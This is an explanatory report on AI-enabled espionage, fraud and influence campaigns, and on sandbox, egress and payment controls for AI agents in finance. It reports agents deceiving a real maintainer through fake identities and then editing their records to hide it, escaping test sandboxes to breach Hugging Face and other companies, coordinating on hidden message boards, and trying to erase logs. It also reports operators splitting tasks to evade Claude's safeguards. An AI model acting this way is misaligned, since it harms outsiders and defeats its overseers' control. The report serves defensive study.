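Maintaining a false identity used to require a person's constant, patient attention. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had an agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then hold political conversations with his contacts in his name. The highest message volume comes from a commercial fraud, a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Assuming a person can write 500 such messages a day, sending that many in the same period would take nearly 340 people. The company behind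 the apps still had to recruit real people for live video calls, which the personas couldn't handle.

Operators who use a company's AI model give that company a record of the operation. Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and rerouted internet traffic, but named their employers and job titles in their conversations with Claude. Automation also leaves patterns. A French advertising company ran about 70 false news sites that looked independent until several published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. An operator can avoid giving a provider these records by running an open-weight model on private computers, but that model may be weaker.

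### GTG-1002 and later espionage

The best-known case of AI-run espionage is a campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and mentions technology companies and government agencies among the victims, but no bank.

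Human operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The agents then surveyed the networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At a few points the operators approved the next stage, such as the first break-in or the final choice of what to steal.

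Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, so the figure measures the amount of activity. One human decision about whom to attack may matter more than many automated probes. The company's example of a break-in is easier to interpret, with the agent working for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise about 25 break-ins at a time.

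Claude also often overstated its findings, claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They may also help defenders, since an agent that tries an invalid credential on a live system can leave a record of the failed login for the victim to find.

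Outside researchers were sceptical when the report appeared. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check for the same intruder. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such compliance from models that often frustrate ordinary users. Anthropic corrected one claim in its announcement, changing it from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

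Beaumont's objection is sound. The report contains no indicators of compromise, doesn't set out the evidence for blaming China and gives no data that would let anyone outside the investigation check the 80–90% figure. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it uses the case to recommend Claude for defence. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that models have carried out long attacks on poorly monitored networks in AISI's simulations, so the account is plausible.

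Anthropic's 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about evidence by listing indicators for several cases. In one, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, military bodies and drone manufacturers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic found the activity consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. Microsoft had independently described part of the operation in July, which makes this case better supported than GTG-1002.

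This operator's agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Once defenders can recognise an intruder's tools, the intruder normally has to build new ones, which gives the defenders time. Automatic rewriting shortens that time. A bank that relies on recognising known malware is therefore more exposed than one that watches for unusual behaviour, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of e-mails.

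A second 2026 case involved a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about 50 organisations, some of them in finance. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-day vulnerabilities in a month. Some of these may not be real, because models can fabricate vulnerabilities as well as credentials. The group validated several other vulnerabilities in its own laboratory.

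Neither case shows how common such operations are. Anthropic chose them as the most notable it had found and says they aren't typical misuse.

### False employees

A spy who gets a job at a company receives a credential from the company. North Korea has placed remote IT workers in companies this way on a large scale, and they earn money for the government and sometimes steal data. On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against 14 people accused of helping such workers get jobs at more than 70 American companies. According to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*, the department believes about $3 million went to sanctioned entities that North Korea controls. A court has yet to test these allegations.

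The scheme depends on helpers in the United States who receive employers' laptops, keep them running at home and install software that lets workers abroad use them. The FBI searched more than 40 suspected "laptop farms" in Texas in September and seized about 187 devices. According to the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), the workers couldn't receive the hardware, defeat location checks or pass identity verification without such helpers.

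The methods in the October case are old-fashioned. The indictment alleges that the conspirators had a helper hire an actor for an in-person interview, and that one false employee submitted a note from a supposed psychologist to avoid using a camera. The FBI added that workers pay Americans in financial difficulty to do video interviews and to provide fingerprints and urine samples. VOA does not mention AI in its account, so it would be a guess to say that AI produced the false documents or faces in this scheme.

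Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) describes an earlier case in which North Korean operatives used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some of them couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. People still had to supply the face, the address and the fingerprints. Good work therefore no longer shows that the person on the payroll can do the job. Requiring new staff to collect their laptop in person would stop a worker abroad who has no local helper, but a paid stand-in could still collect it.

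The wages paid to fraudulent North Korean IT workers are small for a large employer. TechTarget's *DOJ indicts 5 individuals in North Korea IT worker scam* reports that a January 2025 indictment covered at least 64 companies, ten of which had paid at least $866,255 in total, or about $87,000 each. The workers' access to code and data is a bigger danger. The FBI has seen them copy their employers' code to personal accounts, steal confidential data and demand money to keep it private. The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) lists "cyber support" among the affected sectors, and a fraudulent employee at a security supplier might also be able to reach that supplier's customers.

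### Sanctions evasion

The false workers' wages also let North Korea evade sanctions, which forbid American companies to pay its government. The FBI estimates that the government receives 85–90% of what the workers earn. In the January 2025 case, the defendants allegedly received the wages in American bank accounts and laundered most of the money through a Chinese account. Each payment looked like an ordinary salary, so a bank that compared names with a sanctions list would have found nothing. A better warning sign would have been several salaries from unrelated employers arriving in one account and soon being transferred to China.

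In the clearest documented case of AI being used to evade trade restrictions, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made products. Claude drafted enquiries in three languages that hid the final customer. It also helped work out the mark-up at each stage of the route. In briefings, the manager described the arrangement as a way around European controls. Anthropic points out that this kind of misuse is hard to detect because each request, such as asking for a quotation, is unremarkable.

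A bank that handled one of the payments would face the same problem. It might see only a Hong Kong company paying a supplier, with tidy paperwork in the right language. Inconsistent documents have often exposed such arrangements, but a model can make the documents consistent at almost no cost.

Anthropic's description of the Moscow case doesn't show AI opening bank accounts or moving the money. A Russian-speaking criminal described in the same report did automate the opening of verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces, and stockpiled them for later use. A sanctioned government would have an obvious use for such accounts, but connecting the two is an inference.

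### Campaigns against confidence in a bank

Covert influence campaigns try to change what people believe while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic describes nine that used Claude and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (material confined to a single community on one platform) to six. Five of the campaigns show that the amount of material has little to do with its reach.

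| Campaign | Output or apparatus | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| News network of a French advertising company | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 false accounts | 2 |
| False news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily items, many for a local radio station | 4 |

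AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to get people's attention. The French network published thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read. The Russian operation reached more people because it had a radio station.

None of the nine campaigns targeted a bank or a currency. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Anthropic mainly sees how its own models are used and published a selection of cases. A campaign against a bank would also need to achieve less than a political one, because it would only have to worry some depositors for long enough that they moved their money.

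In February 2025 two British organisations, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper, showed 500 British bank customers AI-generated claims that a bank was unsafe. About a third said they were "extremely likely" to move their money, and another 27% said "somewhat likely". The organisations estimated that £10 of social media advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits.

That estimate is almost certainly too high. With an average balance of £10,000, £10 of advertising would have to persuade 100 customers to empty their accounts. If the £10 bought 2,000 views, one view in 20 would have to lead to a withdrawal, even if every viewer were a customer of the bank. People also often don't do what they say they will in a survey, and this survey gave them no time to see the bank's denial. The study does suggest that a false story about a bank can sound credible, but an attacker would need more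 than a credible story.

Experiments in which people talk with AI provide stronger evidence that it can persuade. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political questions with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more effective, and instructions alone made it up to 27% more effective. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which wouldn't matter to an attacker spreading a false rumour. These results may not carry over to a bank run, because the participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas a frightened depositor is more likely to see a headline or hear from a friend. Changing someone's opinion is also easier than getting them to move their savings.

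The clearest precedent for a bank run that officials blamed on a deliberate campaign happened in Bulgaria, before generative AI. On 27 June 2014, customers withdrew about €400 million from First Investment Bank within hours, after messages spread that their deposits were unsafe. The central bank spoke of an organised attack, and the police made arrests. But another large Bulgarian bank had collapsed a week earlier, so customers already had reason to be nervous, which makes it hard to tell how much the messages contributed. An AI campaign would raise the same problem, because rumours do most damage to banks that people already doubt. Investigators could probably show who spread a rumour more easily than they could show that it caused the run.

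### Deception that nobody ordered

In all these cases a person wanted to deceive, but in July 2026 AISI found that agents had deceived outsiders on their own initiative during the earlier test that led it to tighten its controls. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

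In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent had also mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

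AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge, and had neither told them to deceive anyone nor forbidden it. It had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the filters developers use to block dangerous requests. In some runs, a faulty task description led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI stresses that no agent broke out of its sandbox.

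The 8% rate (ten of 122 runs) doesn't measure how often agents deceive people in ordinary use, because the test combined hard hacking tasks with conditions that the public versions of the models don't have. The rate also varied widely by model. Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined.

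The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, which an investigator could have counted as one incident or as 30. The count could also rise, as AISI is still searching its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

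It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes. This matters for judging the model's character, but the maintainer faced the same pressure either way. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI declined to give interviews. AISI does intend to have METR review the incident, which would provide an outside check.

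For a financial firm, the most relevant finding is that an agent may deceive someone because doing so helps it finish a task. An invoice agent that needs a manager's approval might write to a supplier in the name of an invented colleague. This example is conjecture, and an ordinary office task would put much less pressure on the agent than an apparently impossible hacking challenge. The supplier would have trouble telling such a message from a fraudster's, and the company might not know the message existed.

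### Who did it and who can prove it

CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) highlights Anthropic's conclusion that investigators can no longer reliably use an intrusion's sophistication to judge whether a government or an amateur was behind it. One French-speaking activist, working alone with AI, gained access to at least 14 of 42 targets, including political parties and media organisations. Clumsy language is also a weaker clue now, because an operator who knows no Arabic can write in Syrian dialect.

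Anthropic (2026) studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse and concluded that how operators orchestrate their work now separates high-risk from low-risk operators better than technical skill does. This helps investigators decide which accounts to investigate first, but it doesn't identify the people behind them.

Several parties hold pieces of the evidence.

| Holder | What it can show | What it usually can't show |
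|---|---|---|
| Model provider | What the operator asked for and what the model produced | What happened after the output left the provider's systems |
| Victim | What the intruder touched and when | Who gave the orders, or whether an agent did the work |
| Social media or code platform | Which accounts acted together | Which model wrote the messages |
| Employer or bank | Who was hired or paid, and where the money went | Who was using a stolen identity |

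Governments can compel some of these parties to hand over their records and can then compare those records with secret intelligence, but outsiders may never see the result.

A provider can learn a good deal from its records about how an operation worked without learning who paid for it. Anthropic traced the 70 false news sites to a named advertising company but couldn't confirm who the company's customers were. It has only low confidence that the operator who tried to recruit informants in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. Its firmest attributions tend to combine its own records with someone else's. For instance, an outside investigative group provided the first tip about the Russian operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved.

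Even the model named in a product may not be the one that answers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If so, Anthropic would hold the relevant records of requests that users believed had gone to Kimi.

Stolen keys are a more immediate problem for a bank. Several of the criminals in Anthropic's report ran their attacks with AI credentials stolen from legitimate customers, which made the customers look responsible. If an intruder used a bank's key this way, the provider's records would attribute the requests to the bank. To show that someone else had sent them, the bank would need its own record of the requests its agents had sent, kept where neither the agents nor an intruder could alter it.

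## What a sandbox has to achieve

To keep a record out of an agent's reach, a firm needs a boundary around the agent's workspace, which a sandbox should provide. But in 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered real companies' systems from test environments that the testers believed were cut off from the internet. A firm should therefore check its sandbox for six properties.

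| Property | A test the firm can run |
|---|---|
| No path to systems outside the task | List every system the sandbox can contact, and every system those can contact, and try to reach each one |
| Egress control enforced outside the sandbox | Take full control of the sandbox and try to contact a forbidden address |
| No reusable credentials inside | Copy everything in the sandbox to another computer and check that nothing in the copy opens an account |
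| Limits on computing and running time | Start a task that never finishes and check that an outside system stops it |
| Clean reset | Leave a file behind and look for it in the next run, including in any service that both runs use |
| Records the agent cannot alter | Take full control of the sandbox, try to delete the evidence and compare it with the copy kept outside |

The tester needs full control inside the sandbox because an agent may gain it too. A network filter that runs inside the sandbox can pass every test an ordinary user runs and still be useless against an agent that can switch it off.

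Even a strict sandbox often needs an outside connection to the model, because the model usually runs on other computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this the only outside connection allowed by default when outside companies test its unreleased models' hacking ability. The keys for the connection stay outside the sandbox, and the testers verify the configuration before every test.

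### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in sandboxes that had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could install software from a package store, an internal service that fetched programs from the internet. Every sandbox that used the store was therefore indirectly connected to the internet through it.

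From 8 July 2026, agents used previously unknown flaws in the store to get online. They targeted Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, as a possible source of the answers to their test. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents got online, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

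On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox into the virtual machine underneath and tried to contact the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls outside the sandbox blocked it at first, but the agent then got out through the package store. An egress control therefore depends on the security of the services it leaves open.

Many sandboxes also used the same credential for the store, so agents that OpenAI meant to work separately could leave notes there for one another and share what they had found. On 5 July, OpenAI took the store offline after the agents' activity crashed it. It removed the shared credential from new runs and rebuilt the store, which happened to erase the notes. By 8 July the agents had started a new message board. In a later run, agents found material that earlier ones had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Giving each run a fresh sandbox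 helped little while the store kept what previous agents had written.

The case for limiting running time comes from the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up. Agents that were allowed more reasoning also took part in the discussions more often. A time limit cuts such efforts short, but an agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't finish. For example, an invoice agent should be able to hand an invoice to a clerk when the purchase order is missing.

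The models sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its monitors used, although a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. The bigger problem was that people didn't act on what they saw. An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, and an alert led staff to the board again on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several chances to intervene.

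OpenAI has since required high-risk code to run in sandboxes built on virtual machines, with two independent layers of network control and a short list of approved destinations. It removed the package store from the research environment. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI tuned the monitoring to this kind of behaviour after the incident.

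The company also paused part of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new protections add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some aspects of training. That figure includes extra monitoring by AI models, so isolation alone adds less. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the breach and the company's early concerns about Astra's hacking ability as reasons for the pause.

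The August measures were not enough, and a second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool-using work with its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

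### The open connection at Irregular

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The runs used test environments built by Irregular, the security company that also evaluated Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

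In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

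Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, with incidents usually beginning hundreds of steps into a run. A short trial can easily miss incidents this rare, but at a rate of one in 10,000, a programme of 10,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one.

Such incidents can also stay hidden for months. The earliest of the three dated from April. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a fourth incident, from January, that came to light only in August.

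Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from two other clients, Meta and OpenAI, also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, Irregular traced Meta's case to the fault that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

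In May, Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it had found in public records, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. It said it had seen no need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped by itself. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in, so a firm can't rely on a model stopping by itself as a boundary.

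| Case | Date in 2026 | Consequence | What failed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | Code ran on 41 servers; agents took credentials and data | A shared service with unknown flaws | Virtual machines, two network layers, approved destinations |
| Anthropic | January to July | Models entered outside systems in four incidents | Internet access left on by mistake | Checks before each test, live monitoring |
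| Meta | Disclosed in August | A model compromised an outside organisation | Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular disabled the test and added safeguards |
| Google | May | A model entered three companies' systems | Internet access left on by mistake | Irregular changed its testing process |
| OpenAI training run | September | An agent contacted an outside chatbot | A filter on internet addresses | Pause until OpenAI had more safeguards |

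### Why the remedies differ

One attempt to open a public website from inside Irregular's test environment would have revealed the mistake. The same check would not have revealed a problem in OpenAI's sandbox, because the direct route to the internet was closed.

A misconfigured sandbox calls for a better routine. A stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the models didn't need to break out of the one they were in. Somebody has to test the boundary before every run, and the client and the supplier have to agree in writing which of them is responsible for closing it. Irregular also plans to check repeatedly that its fictional company names don't belong to real companies, because one that did led several models to a real website.

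If a sandbox fails even though it was configured correctly, its design has to change. The firm has to assume that undiscovered flaws exist and arrange its defences so that no single flaw can defeat them. If two independent layers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both fail that year is one in 10,000. But if both layers let traffic through the same package store, and the store has a 1% chance of failing, the total risk stays at about 1% however good the layers are.

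OpenAI's case doesn't fit the second group perfectly. The flaws in the package store were unknown, but OpenAI had chosen to give many sandboxes the same credential and a service that could reach the internet. It also had warnings from May onwards. Anthropic admits it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, and a review of its sandboxes found further misconfigurations, though none that led to a compromise outside them. The UK institute's 122 runs, in which agents deceived outsiders, belong to neither group because the institute had deliberately opened the internet connection.

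Anthropic's models had been more willing to attack because they thought everything they could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of telling a model that it has no access. That instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured and the model can get online. The model may ignore it, however, so the egress control has to block access regardless.

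### Four strengths of isolation

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. A program that takes over the kernel controls everything that depends on it.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed and convenience | When it is enough |
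|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | The kernel, and often files and network, within set rules | Almost none | A tool the firm wrote itself, handling simple data |
| Container | The kernel, but with its own view of files and network | Starts in about a second or less; little slowdown | Keeping trusted programs apart |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The hardware and the software that divides it up | Uses more memory; some work runs slower | Code an agent writes, or files from strangers |
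| Separate hardware and network | Nothing, apart from links the firm adds | Extra machines, slow set-up, awkward transfers | Tests of dangerous models, or systems where one escape would be intolerable |

A restricted process is an ordinary program that the operating system blocks from opening certain files or making certain requests. The rules are easy to get wrong because a program may need hundreds of permissions to run. A container packages a program with its own files, so the program appears to have a computer to itself. Firms like containers because they can start thousands of them with little overhead, but one flaw in the kernel they share can expose every container on the machine.

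A lightweight virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break through a much smaller layer of software to reach the host. OpenAI's experience supports using virtual machines for capable agents. Before the incident, its sandboxes were containers, and two agents got out of them in one day. Its sandboxes now have to be virtual machines.

The delay in starting a sandbox matters less to a company processing invoices than to an AI developer. If a fresh virtual machine takes two seconds to start, using one for each of 1,000 invoices adds about 33 minutes of waiting a month. A developer that starts a million sandboxes would lose about 23 days of machine time.

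An agent on separate hardware doesn't share a computer with other systems, but it may still share a network with them. A machine in a locked room with an internet cable left plugged in by mistake is less isolated than a container with no network connection. A firm should therefore choose the type of sandbox and the permitted connections separately, and test both.

### The invoice agent's sandbox

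The company with the invoice agent could use a lightweight virtual machine, because the agent opens attachments from people the company doesn't know. The program that runs the agent's loop stays outside the virtual machine and keeps the record there, so the agent can't change the record. The company deletes the virtual machine after each invoice and stops any task that runs for more than ten minutes.

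The sandbox may contact three systems: a mail store, the accounting system and a payment gateway. The mail store holds copies of incoming messages and can't send mail. The gateway is a small program that runs on a separate machine and holds the bank credential. The agent gives the gateway an invoice number, an amount and an account, and the gateway submits the payment.

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
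| An e-mail tells the agent to send customer records to a website | The egress control blocks the connection |
| A malicious attachment takes over the virtual machine | The intruder can use only the three connections, and only until the task ends |
| An intruder copies the sandbox to look for the bank login | The copy doesn't contain it |
| The agent looks for other computers on the company's network | It can't reach them |
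| The agent keeps trying to process an impossible invoice | The time limit stops it |
| An e-mail persuades the agent to pay a thief's account | The payment goes through |
| The agent splits an invoice to avoid an approval threshold | Both payments go through |

The last two attempts succeed because the agent crosses the boundary in the normal way, using the right connection to make the kind of request the company built it to make. If the gateway accepts any payment, the worst loss is still the €10 million in the account, as it was when the agent held the credential itself. Payment limits define which accounts and amounts the gateway should accept.

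The gateway also resembles OpenAI's package store in that sandboxes can reach it and it can reach the outside world. It should therefore accept only a few simple kinds of request, run no code that an agent supplies, and receive security fixes quickly. An agent could also leave a note in the accounting system, and a later run could read it after the company has deleted the first sandbox. The company should at least know which fields an agent can write to and clear those it doesn't need.

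### Banks need live connections

In a sealed test environment, any contact with the outside world is a sign of trouble. But a bank's payment agent has to contact outside systems all day, so the bank must tell bad requests from good ones on the same connection. Besides running the simple website check, the bank has to test what else can pass through each permitted connection.

A bank also can't shut down its payment agents as easily as OpenAI could stop a hacking test, which no customer depended on.

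A bank's agent would probably try to escape less often than the incidents suggest, because the models in them, like those in the UK institute's runs, faced hard hacking tasks without their usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. But a bank that runs 100 times as many tasks could still see the same number of attempts, and each would start closer to real money.

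The Irregular cases matter to banks for two further reasons. First, banks buy tests and software from outside suppliers, and a bank may believe a supplier has closed a connection when the supplier believes it was asked to leave it open. A bank should therefore run the boundary test itself or watch the supplier do it. Second, somebody else's agent could target a bank by accident. Anthropic's models got in mostly through weak passwords and services that required no password, and a bank can fix both without knowing anything about AI.

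Regulators have so far emphasized supervision more than isolation. CNA reports that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance, published on 15 October, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The Board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Requiring approval before important actions complements a sandbox because it covers harmful requests sent over a permitted connection, but it doesn't stop an agent that finds a way around the approver.

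### Isolation against usefulness

Critics of strict isolation argue that each closed connection makes an agent less useful. An invoice agent without web access, for example, can't look up a new supplier in a company register. Irregular makes a similar argument about tests, since real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI's package store was a compromise between isolation and usefulness, because agents that can't install software can't do much programming.

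The objection is strongest against a permanent ban, but a firm can instead open a connection for one task and close it afterwards. Suppose 50 of the company's 1,000 monthly invoices come from new suppliers, and each requires ten minutes of access to the register. The connection would be open for 500 minutes a month, or about 1% of the time, and only to one website. The program outside the sandbox should open it after checking that the supplier is new, because egress controls don't restrict an agent that can open its own connections.

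The company can reduce the risk further by splitting web access and payment gateway access between two tasks. One task looks up the supplier and returns the registered name and address, and the other makes the payment from a separate sandbox with no web access. A hostile web page could still supply a false address, but it couldn't reach the gateway directly.

Another option is to let agents read stored copies of web pages. OpenAI now allows only this kind of service for its high-risk research, and permits live access for other work case by case. An earlier version of the service let agents do more than read. In May, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face with login tokens that other people had accidentally made public. A look-up service should be able to send only page requests, though even these can carry some data out.

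Granting access per task also takes staff time. Somebody has to decide which tasks justify which connections, and a clerk who receives 50 requests a day may soon approve them all without reading them. If standard rules covered the common cases, a person would have to decide only the unusual ones. A thorough overhaul can take many engineers away from other work. In the spring of 2026, months before the delay it announced in November, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

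A company with one invoice agent has a much smaller job, because the agent needs few connections and most of its tasks are alike. The company can block web access for 95% of invoices without losing anything, but it has to leave the payment gateway open for nearly every task.

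## What access controls and payment limits have to achieve

The payment gateway has to stay open, so the safety of the company's money depends on which requests it accepts. Access controls restrict what the agent may request, and payment limits cap the loss if the gateway wrongly accepts a request. A firm shouldn't rely on the agent to restrain itself. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurance company in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files. To prevent harm, the system receiving such a request has to refuse it.

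### Six steps from identity to withdrawal

The company can build its access controls in six steps, starting with a separate identity for each agent. If the invoice agent, a refund agent and two clerks all use one login to the gateway, the company can't tell who sent a strange payment, and it can't block one of them without blocking all four. JPMorgan pointed out in a July 2026 letter, which the Financial Stability Board published, that an agent may act under its own identity, on behalf of a particular person or as a privileged part of a system. The choice matters because an agent acting for a clerk should never be able to do more than the clerk can.

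The second step is to record who delegated what to the agent. An entry might state that the head of accounts allows the invoice agent to pay approved invoices of up to €60,000 each until 31 March. The end date keeps the permission from lasting longer than it is needed. If the invoice agent hands part of its work to another agent, the record should show both delegations, and the second agent should receive no more authority than the first.

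Third, the company issues a short-lived credential for each task. When an invoice arrives by e-mail, a small program outside the sandbox finds the purchase order and gives the agent a token that is valid for ten minutes and covers one invoice, one account and one maximum amount. Someone who steals the token can do little except pay that supplier up to that amount. This works only if the program takes the account number from the company's supplier records and not from the e-mail.

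Fourth, the gateway checks every action, not just the login, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The gateway compares each request with the token, the delegation record and the running totals. It could catch the agent that split an invoice in two to avoid an approval threshold, since both payments would count towards the same purchase order.

These checks also put least privilege into practice. The invoice agent needs to read the mail store, look up purchase orders and propose payments. It doesn't need to create suppliers, change bank details or open payroll files, so the company should block those actions. A firm that isn't sure what an agent needs can log which permissions it uses for a month and then remove the rest, with a way to restore them for rare jobs such as closing the yearly accounts. It should repeat this review whenever the agent changes. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks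 Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change "if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts".

The fifth step separates proposing a payment from approving it. A fixed rule in the gateway can approve small payments to known suppliers, and a person can approve the rest. A second AI agent is a weak approver if it runs on the same model and reads the same e-mail, because a message that misled the first agent may well mislead the second.

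Finally, the company must be able to withdraw permission immediately. A gateway that looks up a token's current status at each request will reject a cancelled token at once, but one that checks only that the token is genuine will accept it until it expires. The company also has to cancel any authority the agent has passed on and any payments waiting in a queue. Otherwise, if an employee blocks the agent at 14:00, a fraudulent batch scheduled for 16:00 will still be paid.

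### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident at the computing company Tymshare. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

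Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. A program uses its own authority to carry out a request for someone who lacks that authority, and the system checks only the program's permissions. The invoice agent is in the same position when a stranger's e-mail hijacks it. A stronger password for the agent wouldn't help, because nobody has impersonated it.

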